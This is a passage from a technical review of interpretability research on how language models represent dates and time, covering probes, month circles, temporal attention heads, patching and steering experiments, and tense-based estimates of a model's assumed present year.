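The researchers fixed the reference point R at 2025 because they thought a fitted value would mix time with other properties of the years. To estimate it separately, they used a five-year window to look for where a model rates neighboring years as least alike. They found a fairly clear reference point in five models: 2010 in Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 in Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 in Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 in GPT-4o. They caution that other properties of the years also affect these estimates. The estimates are better evidence for a special region in the recent past than for a reference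 point at 2025.

To see where in the model each distance appears, the researchers fitted linear probes to the activation at the last token of the rating prompt at each layer. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic distance became decodable in the early layers, then faded in the middle and late layers as the reference-year distance became decodable. In the larger Llama models, the reference-year distance caught up with the logarithmic distance near the last layer, and both remained decodable. The digit-edit distance also gained importance in the late layers of several larger models. The researchers describe this as a progression from plain numbers to an orientation in time. But the model prepares its rating at the last token, so a probe on the late layers may be picking up the answer rather than a general arrangement of years. Probing the same layers while the model reads ordinary sentences containing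 years would help distinguish the two.

### A compressed scale within one century

Modell and colleagues used only the years 1900 to 1999, which avoided the boundary at 2000. They isolated the year-related part of GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. They measured distances along the resulting curve by connecting each point to its nearest neighbors and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two points.

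The points were almost perfectly in order, with a Spearman rank correlation of over 0.99 between year and position, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, and distances on this scale correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901.

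This is better evidence for compression than the similarity ratings because every year in the set begins with the same two digits and lies on the same side of the reference point. But it comes from one small, old model, and Modell and colleagues chose the formula after an even scale had failed. They did not test whether another reference year, such as 2010 or 2030, would fit equally well.

They also suggest why a model might represent years along a curve. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation. A weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the year if the years lie on a straight line, but on a curve it can also peak in the middle. That would be useful for a property that belongs to one period, such as being close to the Second World War.

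### Tokenization and the straightness of the path

Tokenization can distort the shape before the model processes the year. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, receives each digit as a separate token. Karkada and colleagues found that its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other, because all three activations come from a final "5" that follows a "3".

Bhatia and colleagues asked whether such splitting makes models worse at date questions, or whether the arrangement of years inside the model matters more. They took 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each in four date formats, which gave 15,000 questions. They scored the tokenization of each date with

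F = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × delimiter + 0.1 × extra tokens + 0.5 × divergence

Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a unit such as "2034", "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator, and "divergence" measures how far the tokens differ from a clean division into day, month and year. The weights come from five graduate students' ratings of 100 tokenized dates. Gemma 3's tokenizer splits the digits of "October 10, 2034", which gives a score of 0.53. In the Hausa "Oktoba 10, 2034", it also breaks the month into three pieces, and the score rises to 0.78. Oddly, the English "10 October 2034" scores 0.75, although its month is intact and its digits are split in the same way.

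To measure how years are arranged, they averaged activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over contexts in three date formats and computed the R² of a linear readout, which they call temporal linearity. They did the same for months and days. Across models, fragmenting dates more correlated strongly with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). Temporal linearity correlated more strongly with accuracy in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75) than in German (0.44), Arabic (0.34) and Hausa (0.10).

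A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models included both fragmentation and linearity, and accounted for overall differences in difficulty between models and between questions. For Arabic and Hausa, which have far less training text, the standardized coefficient of fragmentation was −0.126. For English, German and Chinese, it was 0.009, hardly distinguishable from zero, while the coefficient of linearity was 0.087. A plausible explanation is that models learn to reassemble split dates when they have plenty of training text, and their performance is then limited by how they arrange dates internally.

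Bhatia and colleagues call their analysis correlational. Better training could well produce both straighter timelines and more correct answers without one causing the other. The analysis also includes only two languages with little training text, a small sample of such languages. The accuracy scores may also reflect how well a model handles prompts that allow only a short final answer. Qwen 3 14B got 17 percent right on average, while the smaller Qwen 3 4B got 42 percent, and a difference in temporal ability seems unlikely to explain that gap.

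In their plots of Qwen 3, the path of years is tangled at layer 0. By layer 21 it is nearly straight in English, German and Chinese but still bent in Hausa. The nearly straight paths don't contradict the curve in GPT-2, because 35 years may be too short a span to show a gentle bend.

### Circles for months and weekdays

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for structures that don't break down into separate one-dimensional features, without looking for months in particular. They used existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own for Mistral, then grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and searched the groups. They found ordered rings for weekdays and months in both models. Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's rings also move up and down in a third dimension, so they are not flat circles.

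To test for a circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe with two outputs instead of one. For month number m, its targets are

( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

so January follows December just as February follows January. They then used the circle to change the model's answer to prompts such as "Four months from January is". They replaced the month's position on the circle with the ideal position of another month, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Because the new position came from the formula above rather than from another run, the circle itself must carry the information that later layers need.

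A model can represent the months in a circle and still fail at calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circle but solved only 10 of the 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 143. Even a model that succeeds may not use the circle to do the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B computes "six months after August" and finds the same mechanism that it uses for ordinary numbers. A set of 28 units performs addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, using repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve. In effect, the model adds 6 to 8 and then has to convert 14 to February. This finding is compatible with the circle if later layers read the starting month from the circle and the shared mechanism does the addition. The intervention by Engels and colleagues changed only the starting month, so it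 doesn't show how the model adds.

Researchers also disagree about whether the weekday ring is continuous. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation from Monday's position toward Tuesday's. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for such intermediate positions in ordinary web text. For each excerpt ending in a weekday, the researchers substituted the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations to remove the effect of context common to all seven. The resulting activations formed seven separate clusters. The scatter within each cluster was 0.23 times the ring's radius, while neighboring weekdays were about 0.87 times the radius apart. Context mostly moves the whole ring without turning it. A model can evidently produce an intermediate position when the wording calls for one, but ordinary text seldom does,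 so seven points in a circular order describe the usual case better than a continuous ring.

Calendar dates fill the circle more densely than months do. Modell and colleagues gave an OpenAI embedding model the days from "1st January" to "31st December", and the resulting embeddings formed a loop. Distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the year.

### How word statistics produce circles and curves

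Simple word vectors contain the same shapes, and Karkada and colleagues worked out why. They start from a score for each pair of words i and j:

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) )

P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would by chance. Training a word-vector model amounts to finding vectors whose products reproduce these scores.

An invented example with four seasons shows how a circle arises. Each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighboring season and 0.2 with the opposite season. The coordinates of the vectors come from the eigenvectors of this table of scores, which are the patterns that the table only multiplies by a constant (the eigenvalue).

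| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The top row is the same for every season, so it can't separate them. The next two rows give winter the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), which lie on a circle in the right order. The last row has a smaller effect, raising winter and summer and lowering spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues see the same bend with the months. The calculation requires only that the scores depend on the interval between seasons and decrease as it grows.

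A similar calculation applies to years, although they don't wrap around. In Wikipedia, the scores for pairs of years fall roughly exponentially as the years get further apart. The resulting patterns are again waves. The largest rises from the earliest year to the latest, the next changes direction once, and the smaller ones oscillate faster. Plotting the two largest against each other gives an open horseshoe, and including more adds ripples. A linear probe can combine these waves to recover the year. The largest puts the years in roughly the right order, and the faster ones correct the spacing, so the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves used. In this account, the curve and the probe's accuracy have the same cause.

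Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, with some deviations. The path of years in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the scores no longer depend on the interval alone. The word "may" lies off the circle of months because of its other meaning. In Gemma 2, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt begins "The month of the year is", which suggests that the model's computation can correct the initial shape produced by word statistics.

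*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to symmetries other than a shift along a line or around a cycle, and recovers the circle of months as a special case. The proofs in both papers cover word vectors. For full language models, the evidence for the theory is how well its predictions match the models' representations.

The theory assumes that every stretch of time is alike, but some periods are written about far more than others. *The Other Mind* found that in three embedding models, years far in the past or future cluster together, and future years are especially similar to each other. It suggests this is because little text distinguishes one future year from another. This uneven coverage might also explain part of the compressed scale, without any reference to a present.

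### Whether a statistical origin counts against a representation of time

Word vectors have the circle but can't answer questions, so finding a circle in a language model is no evidence that the model uses it. GPT-2 also has the circle but fails the month problems. Given the statistical explanation for the circle, inferring an ability from a shape requires more evidence than the shape itself.

The shape can still be related to time. Karkada and colleagues recovered the order of the months from ten strongly seasonal words, without using the scores between pairs of months. They could not recover it from the number words "one" to "seventeen". The order therefore carries information about the seasons, even though it reaches the model through word counts. This information serves as a representation if later layers use it, and the intervention shows that they do for months and weekdays in Mistral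 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The origin matters more for what the representation is accurate about. A timeline learned from text is more detailed for periods that people write about more. It is useful for judging which events or words belong together, but it would be a poor way to count the years between 1912 and 1947. A model that answers such questions correctly may well use its general mechanisms for handling numbers instead.

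## Testing whether the model uses its date representations

Engels and colleagues could conclude that later layers use the circle of months because the answer changed when they moved a month along it. To find out whether a model also uses its representations of years and historical periods, experimenters have to intervene on those too. They have four main ways of doing so, which all fit one formula. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), which suppresses or amplifies time-related features to see how a model's answers change, multiplies an activation n by one number and adds another:

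n′ = mn + a

Here n can be the output of a single unit, of a larger component or of a whole layer.

| Intervention | m | a | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | 0 | 0 | The component contributes to the answer |
| Fixing a neuron | 0 | A chosen constant | Its value affects which date the model gives |
| Activation patching | 0 | The activation from another run | An activation that occurs naturally carries the date |
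| Steering | 1 | A multiple of a chosen direction | A direction found with some prompts changes the date in others |

Each row supports a more specific claim than the row above it. Steering supports the most specific claim, but it is more likely than patching to create an activation that never occurs in ordinary use.

All four need two controls. The experimenter should repeat the intervention on random components or directions, since any large disturbance may change the date the model gives, and test unrelated tasks to see whether the intervention damages the model more generally. Reading the answers also helps, because the probability of the right date can rise while the generated text becomes incoherent. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* therefore measures both probabilities and the accuracy of the answers.

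### Removing the attention heads for dated facts

The attention part of a layer has several heads, each of which brings in information from different earlier tokens. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that models need to recall facts that change over time, such as who was president of South Korea in 1999. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

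To find candidates, they estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the right answer for a given year:

S = log p(answer, full model) − log p(answer, model without the connection)

The researchers kept the connections with a score above 0.1. Then they did the same for facts that don't depend on the year, such as the color of the inside of a fruit, and looked for heads that appeared only for dated facts. Llama 2 had two such "temporal heads", in layers 15 and 18, and the other models had one each. The Llama 2 heads attend strongly to the opening phrase ("In 1999") and to the subject that follows it, so they may connect the year to that person or country.

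Park and colleagues then removed these heads by setting their output to zero. For each dated fact, they measured the probability of the right answer relative to answers that are correct for other years. The table gives averages before and after removal. Results for the two kinds of facts are in percent, and results for trivia questions are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

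| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Accuracy drops noticeably only on the dated facts, and the averages hide large differences among the seven kinds of dated facts tested. Phi-3-mini has the largest drop, almost all of it from questions about national defense budgets, where average accuracy fell from 73.7 to 11.5 percent. Accuracy on the other six kinds fell by an average of only 0.7 points. In Llama 2, nearly half of the drop comes from questions about each year's highest-grossing film, where accuracy fell from 23.1 to 9.4 percent. It fell from 80.7 to 75.6 percent on questions about presidents and from 27.5 to 21.3 percent on questions about chief executives. Questions about GDP and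 inflation are of little use here because the models scored only about 10 percent on most of them before the removal. These questions cover eleven years, so guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time if every year has a different figure.

The undated facts and the trivia questions serve as the unrelated tasks, but Park and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove random heads. Dated facts may be easier to disrupt, because every wrong candidate was the right answer in another year. If so, removing any head with similar influence on the output might have the same effect.

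Removing these heads shows that something the answer needs passes through them, but not that they store dates. An unchanged answer would not have ruled the heads out, because other heads might have compensated. Park and colleagues found several more heads in Llama 2 that appear only for dated facts, though less consistently, and call them backup temporal heads.

Their second experiment adds a head's output instead of removing it, and provides part of the missing comparison. They averaged the output over prompts that Llama 2 completes correctly for a given year, such as one about the president of South Korea in 2009. They then multiplied the average by 1, 3 or 6 and added it at the year in a prompt that the model completes incorrectly for that year. In a prompt about Russia in 2009, this changed the model's answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president at the time. A prompt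 about South Korea is unlikely to supply Medvedev's name, so the head probably supplied the year. Park and colleagues tried this with every head in every layer, and the temporal head in layer 18 succeeded most often. The temporal head was also the most successful in Qwen1.5, but it had hardly any effect in Phi-3-mini.

They also varied the wording of the date, for example by replacing "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The same heads still contributed, but less, and sometimes below the threshold of 0.1. They did not appear for facts about Roman numerals or the number of sides of a triangle, so a number alone isn't enough to involve them. This is decent evidence that the heads respond to dates in more than one form, although the contributions were estimated rather than measured by removing the heads under each wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that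 verb tenses in OLMo 2 responded to written years but not to named events, though the two results may differ because of the models rather than the task.

### Holding a neuron at a chosen value

The MLP part of each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a value from the activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that value, to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their date probe. One they found, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b), has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

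They fixed this unit's value on every token to change the predicted decade. The prompts had the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so the next token gives the decade. For each value, they recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book).

As a control, they held nine other neurons from the same layer at fixed values. This control is essential because the most likely token after "19" will be a digit even if the intervention disturbs the model a good deal, so a disturbance could look like a change of date. Ideally, the control neurons should also have output weights of similar size to the tested neuron's, because a neuron with small weights would have little effect on the prediction at any value. If the tested neuron represents time, raising its value should move the prediction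 steadily in one direction, toward either later or earlier decades.

Even a clear result may not mean that the model keeps the date in this neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark expect most features to be spread over many neurons, and they call single neurons the wrong level of analysis in general. Their removal experiment also suggests that L19.3610 does more than supply years. They set it to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles and listed the ten passages where the loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 0.7 halves that probability.

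The correct next token was a digit of a year in only two of the ten passages. In one of these, about the *Carry On* films, the text stopped at "(1958–19", and the probability of the correct "7" fell to about 40 percent of its previous value. In seven others the next token was part of a title, such as the exclamation mark in the album title *Louder!*, and in one it was part of a name. Another time neuron, L18.9387, shows a clearer pattern. Seven of its ten passages mention a year from 1991 to 1993, and what follows is nearly always the title of a song or album. Such a neuron might help the model choose titles that fit the period, which would be a real use of date information in ordinary text. It would also fit better with the model having separate features for different periods than with it having a single timeline. But the lists contain only the most extreme cases, so they don't show how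 much either neuron matters on average.

### Patching the circuit that picks a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible continuation is a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 does this. Their measure is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones:

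score = Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

GPT-2 scored 81.7 percent across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and start years. If all of the probability went to two-digit numbers, that score would mean about 91 percent of it was on valid years.

Hanna and colleagues created the second set of prompts that patching requires by changing the last two digits of every start year to 01. A component that receives "1701" raises the probability of all years after 01. For a war that began in 1732, these include impossible end years such as 1715, so the score falls. The researchers used path patching, a finer version of patching that changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. Patching the direct connection from the MLP in layer 8 to the output lowered performance by 14 percent, while patching its connections to later MLPs lowered it by 39 percent. This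 MLP therefore works mostly by preparing information for later layers.

The resulting circuit has seven of GPT-2's 144 attention heads and four of its twelve MLPs. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 9 to 11 then raise the probability of years after the start year. The last of them mainly raises the probability of roughly the next fifty years, which rules out very long wars. Most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP have little effect. The ten most important ones together produce a rough version of the comparison, which no single neuron does alone.

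To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the true start year only to the paths within it and the 01 year to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7 percent, so the circuit is nearly sufficient. The reverse experiment, with the 01 year in the circuit and the true year everywhere else, gave −36.6 percent, so the circuit is also necessary. Other sets of components of similar size and location scored very low unless they left intact at least one path from the start year through the attention heads and MLPs to the output.

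The activations in this circuit are ordered by year, like those that probes read, but removing the directions that show this order made little difference. After Hanna and colleagues erased all linearly recoverable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, GPT-2 still scored 64.7 percent. This result isn't directly comparable with −36.6, because the 01 prompts supply a misleading year while erasure supplies none. Still, the model must have got most of what it needed in a form a linear probe would miss, or from components the erasure did not affect.

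This circuit compares numbers when certain sentence patterns trigger it, which does not show that GPT-2 represents the order of events. The same circuit completes "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $17.. to $17", preserving 88.9 percent of performance when everything outside it is patched. It also operates when it should not. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still favors numbers above 32, and it makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. Hanna and colleagues add that the MLPs could simply contain a memorized list of the numbers that come after each number.

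Patching can also mislead when it is done in late layers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines questions that a model answers with an outdated fact unless the prompt includes a cue about time. It takes the activation at the last token of the prompt with the cue, patches it into the run without the cue, and measures how often the answer changes at each layer. It sensibly reports the range of layers whose rate is within 0.05 of the highest, rather than just the best layer. But in late layers, the last token's activation may already contain the finished answer, so patching it changes the output without showing how the model used the date. Patching the activations at the date's tokens avoids this problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues narrow the swap further by learning which subspace of the activation to exchange, in their case one that links the year to verb tense.

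### Steering toward a particular year

If the same shift in the activations moves many different prompts toward a later date, the model has something like a general direction for time. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested this with birth years. They asked Llama 2 13B when each of 1,000 well-known people was born. From the activations at the people's names, they extracted the directions that vary most closely with the model's answers. Seven directions together predicted the answers with an R² of 0.91. When they shuffled the birth years or replaced the activations with random ones, no small set of directions predicted the answers.

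They then added each direction at 80 strengths to the model's activations for 100 people they had not used for the fit. The strengths covered the range that occurs in the original activations. The table shows the results for three of the directions, using the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, as the example.

| Strength | Direction 1 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1858 | 1880 |
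| −0.5 | 1619 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1958 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1980 | 2012 |

With directions 4 and 5, the answers move in the expected order, mostly in jumps between long stretches where the year stays the same. Direction 1 breaks this order at negative strengths, where a medium push gives 1619 and a stronger one gives 1815. Ordered changes are much better evidence than a single altered answer, since a random disturbance would rarely put dates in order. They don't show that the model has only one representation of a birth year, because several directions have this effect. They also don't show a coherent change in what the model recalls about the person, since Popper died in 1994 and could not have been born in 2012.

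The shuffled and random versions test whether the directions predict the answers. Steering needs another control, a random direction of the same length. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* includes this comparison for its steering direction, which is the average shift that the cue about time produces. An experimenter should also check whether a supposed birth-year direction raises other numbers, such as the population of a town, because it might just make numbers larger in general.

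A researcher can also mistake a direction that represents the answer for one that represents the date. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two using questions of the form "Two months from March is". One kind of steering vector is the difference between the average activations for two properties of the question, such as two starting months. The other is the difference between last-token activations on prompts that lead to two different answers. Adding the second kind can change the answer from "May" to "June" without changing the model's representation of March.

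Because a straight direction can lead off a curved path of dates, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* steers Llama-2-7b along a fitted curve. It first finds several functions of the release year, f₁ to f_d, that weighted sums of the activation predict well, and then combines them into a position for each year z:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The u's are directions in the activation. Adding vectors that follow this curve makes the model complete sentences about songs, films and books with a chosen year between 1950 and 2020, although fitting the curve still requires the dates of known works. Rotating the first five functions so that each is as localized as possible roughly separates the decades. There may therefore be no single answer to whether the model has a timeline or decade features, because a curve through several dimensions can look like either, depending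 on the chosen axes.

### Steering toward four historical periods

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, try to move a model through more than a thousand years of English and about three thousand years of Chinese. They divide each language into four periods, following the usual divisions of its history.

| Period | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC to 3rd century AD |
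| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th to 12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th to early 20th century |
| Modern | 1700 to the present | Early 20th century to the present |

To find an era direction, they have the model perform fifteen tasks, such as explaining how to treat a cold, while the system prompt holds it to one of the earlier periods. They average the activations over these responses and subtract the average for the same tasks in the Modern period:

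v = average h(historical period) − average h(Modern)

A second version mixes in activations from real historical texts. In both, steering follows the formula

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The added vector is therefore always 5 to 15 percent as long as the activation it changes, which keeps the strength comparable across layers.

An and colleagues also fit a curve through the four periods so that they can steer toward points between them. They reduce the era directions to a few principal components, draw a smooth curve z(t) through the resulting points, and convert any position t back into a steering vector:

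v(t) = μ + U z(t)

Here μ is an average vector and U contains the principal components. They take the curve as evidence that the model represents time continuously, but a smooth curve can be drawn through any four points, so the continuity comes from the method. A plot of many individual responses also shows a curved path from Old to Modern, but those responses come from the same four periods. The reported success rates cover only the three historical periods, not the points between them. Testing continuity would require steering toward an intermediate date and comparing the output with texts from that date.

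Steering clearly changes the model's style. Asked how to live a good life, Qwen2.5-14B begins its answer "Thou shalt know thyselfe first" when steered toward the Early Modern period, and writes in Old English when steered toward the Old English period. An and colleagues also found that steering toward a period raised the probability the model assigned to held-out real texts from that period.

To see whether the model's knowledge changes too, they asked it open questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and dated the people and things in its answers. The anachronism rate is the share that came after the target period, and the precision rate is the share from that period or earlier. The table gives both as percentages, separated by a slash.

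| Model | Plain era direction | Curve only | Curve with historical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, pre-trained | 34 / 36 | 32 / 54 | 26 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 37 / 61 | 36 / 54 | 36 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 19 / 60 | 32 / 57 | 42 / 53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 26 / 74 | 33 / 62 | 45 / 52 |

An and colleagues present the curve with historical texts as their main method, and it works best on the model they feature, the pre-trained Qwen2.5. On Llama and Gemma, the plain direction does better on both measures. The results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points on the 26 percent for pre-trained Qwen2.5.

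By definition, the two rates should add up to 100 percent, but most pairs don't. Answers that contain nothing datable could explain the gap, and if so, a low anachronism rate may partly mean that the model named few things. More importantly, there is no figure for how often the unsteered model names something later than each historical period. Asked about philosophers, the unsteered model could name Plato, Aristotle and Confucius, none of whom would be an anachronism for any of the English periods. Without this baseline, the rates can't show how much knowledge the steering suppresses.

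An and colleagues did try to separate style from knowledge. They wrote sentences with the same meaning in the language of each period, including "Time waits for no one" and its Old English equivalent. The main differences between the activations for these sentences define a style subspace, which they subtracted from the era direction:

v(knowledge) = v − projection of v onto the style subspace

An and colleagues then asked questions about the present, such as which sports are popular now, while steering the models toward the past and requesting modern English. With their main method, subtracting style lowered the anachronism rate from 19 to 17 percent in pre-trained Qwen2.5 and from 38 to 35 percent in the post-trained version, but raised it from 19 to 22 percent in Llama and from 28 to 36 percent in Gemma. The rates in Qwen2.5 stayed low, which is the best evidence in the paper that the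 direction contains more than spelling and grammar. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the subtraction removes only the strongest linear differences in style and may well leave some of the period's vocabulary. For the Old period in particular, anachronisms became more common after the subtraction. An and colleagues concede that they could not fully separate time from style, and that the representation of "when" depends on the representation of "how".

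### Time or language variety

Some results of the cross-language experiments suggest that the representation of time depends on language, although the experiments were meant to show that it doesn't. Adding the Old English direction to a Chinese prompt about a snowstorm produced a poem in Old English, and adding the Old Chinese direction to an English prompt produced Classical Chinese. In one example, adding the Old English direction to an English prompt produced a poem in Chinese, though this may be an error in the table. An and colleagues interpret the switch of language as a sign of a strong, unified representation of time and language. A simpler explanation is that the direction represents the Old English language, since a direction that represented only an early date should have turned modern Chinese into older Chinese.

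They also rotated the English era directions to match the Chinese ones, and vice versa, before transferring them. In pre-trained Qwen2.5, the main method then gave 20 percent anachronisms and a precision rate of 37 percent, much better than the plain direction's 70 and 15 percent. In Gemma it did worse than the plain direction, with 54 percent anachronisms against 47. Even the success in Qwen2.5 is only weak evidence of a shared timeline, because the test used just three historical periods. A rotation in a space of 5,120 dimensions can match any three vectors to any other three if their lengths and the angles between them agree.

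A shared timeline is doubtful because "Early Modern" ends in 1700 for English but in the early twentieth century for Chinese. If the directions match across the two languages, they match stages in the history of a language, not calendar dates. The order of the periods doesn't prove there is a timeline either. Languages change gradually, so Middle English is closer to Early Modern English than Old English is, and a model that represented only the similarity between varieties of English could produce the same order.

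The results therefore show that a few directions can switch a model between varieties of a language, along with some of the subjects and ideas that usually go with them, but not that the model places those varieties on a scale of years. A stronger test would keep the language constant, for example by comparing texts from the 1950s and the 1990s, or modern translations of texts from different centuries. It would then check whether steering changes the year-dependent facts the model states, and whether it still does when the prompt asks for modern English. Training a model on text from one period can lead to the same confusion between language variety and date.

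The cases differ widely in the time scales they cover, and a result at one scale doesn't carry over to another.

| Case | Time scale | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Months | Later layers use the month's position on the circle to answer calendar questions |
| Temporal heads in Llama 2, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3-mini | Single years, mostly 1999–2009 | Some dated answers depend on these heads; adding a head's output can correct the year in Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, but hardly in Phi-3-mini |
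| Comparison circuit in GPT-2 | Years within a century | The model uses the start year to choose a larger number, and compares prices in much the same way |
| Birth-year directions in Llama 2 13B | Years to centuries | Several directions can shift a person's stated birth year earlier or later |
| Curve of release years in Llama-2-7b | Years, 1950–2020 | Moving along the curve can produce a chosen release year |
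| Neuron L19.3610 in Llama-2-7b | Decades of the twentieth century | The neuron can change the predicted decade of a work; its normal role is uncertain |
| Era directions in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Periods of 200 to about 1,500 years | Steering changes the variety of language and probably some of the content; a representation of calendar time remains unproven |

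## Measuring which year the model takes to be the present

The year at which writers switch from "In [year] there were" to "In [year] there will be" depends on when they are writing, so a model's choice of tense can indicate which year it takes to be the present. By contrast, a model can recall that "Bohemian Rhapsody" came out in 1975, and place 1975 before 1990, without treating any year as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the tense switch to measure a model's assumed present, and compared the result with the year that models state when asked. In OLMo 2, the two measures agree to within a year after fine-tuning, but the behaviors they measure arise in different phases of training and seem to depend on different computations.

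### Finding the present from verb tenses

For the associative measurement, an experimenter gives the model the prompt "In [year] there" once for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. For each year y, the experimenter records the probabilities of five possible next words and adds them up in two groups:

past(y) = p(was) + p(were)

future(y) = p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

The associative current year is the first year y in the range where past(y) is less than future(y). With the invented probabilities below, it is 2023.

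| Year | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present and future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 2021 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 2024 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The five verbs together received over 90 percent of the probability on average in each of the 13 pre-trained models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, and the rest went to other words. Present and future forms share a group because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

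The result is a whole year, so it doesn't show how close the comparison was. In the example, moving 0.07 of probability from past to future verbs in the 2022 row would change the answer to 2022. The whole curve is therefore worth looking at as well as the crossing point.

The prompt also has to be simple. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right verb is "were" whatever the present year is, because the people in the sentence are speaking in 2030.

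Van Adrichem and colleagues checked that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. OLMo 2 7B showed the same shift from past to future with other wordings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". Many more verbs can follow these prompts, so the researchers replaced the five words with a list of verb forms from dictionaries. They also tested sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood [was/is] celebratory in [year]", and computed the probability of each complete sentence. In all six models tested, both the past and present versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply. The researchers count this as support for the measure. But we would also expect both versions to drop if the models had seen few mentions of later years, so the result is better evidence about the cutoff than about tense.

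### Estimating the training cutoff

If verb tenses reflect the period of the training text, the associative current year should be close to the pre-training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the two in 13 pre-trained models. They also tried a version with months ("In [year] [month] there") and an older method based on perplexity.

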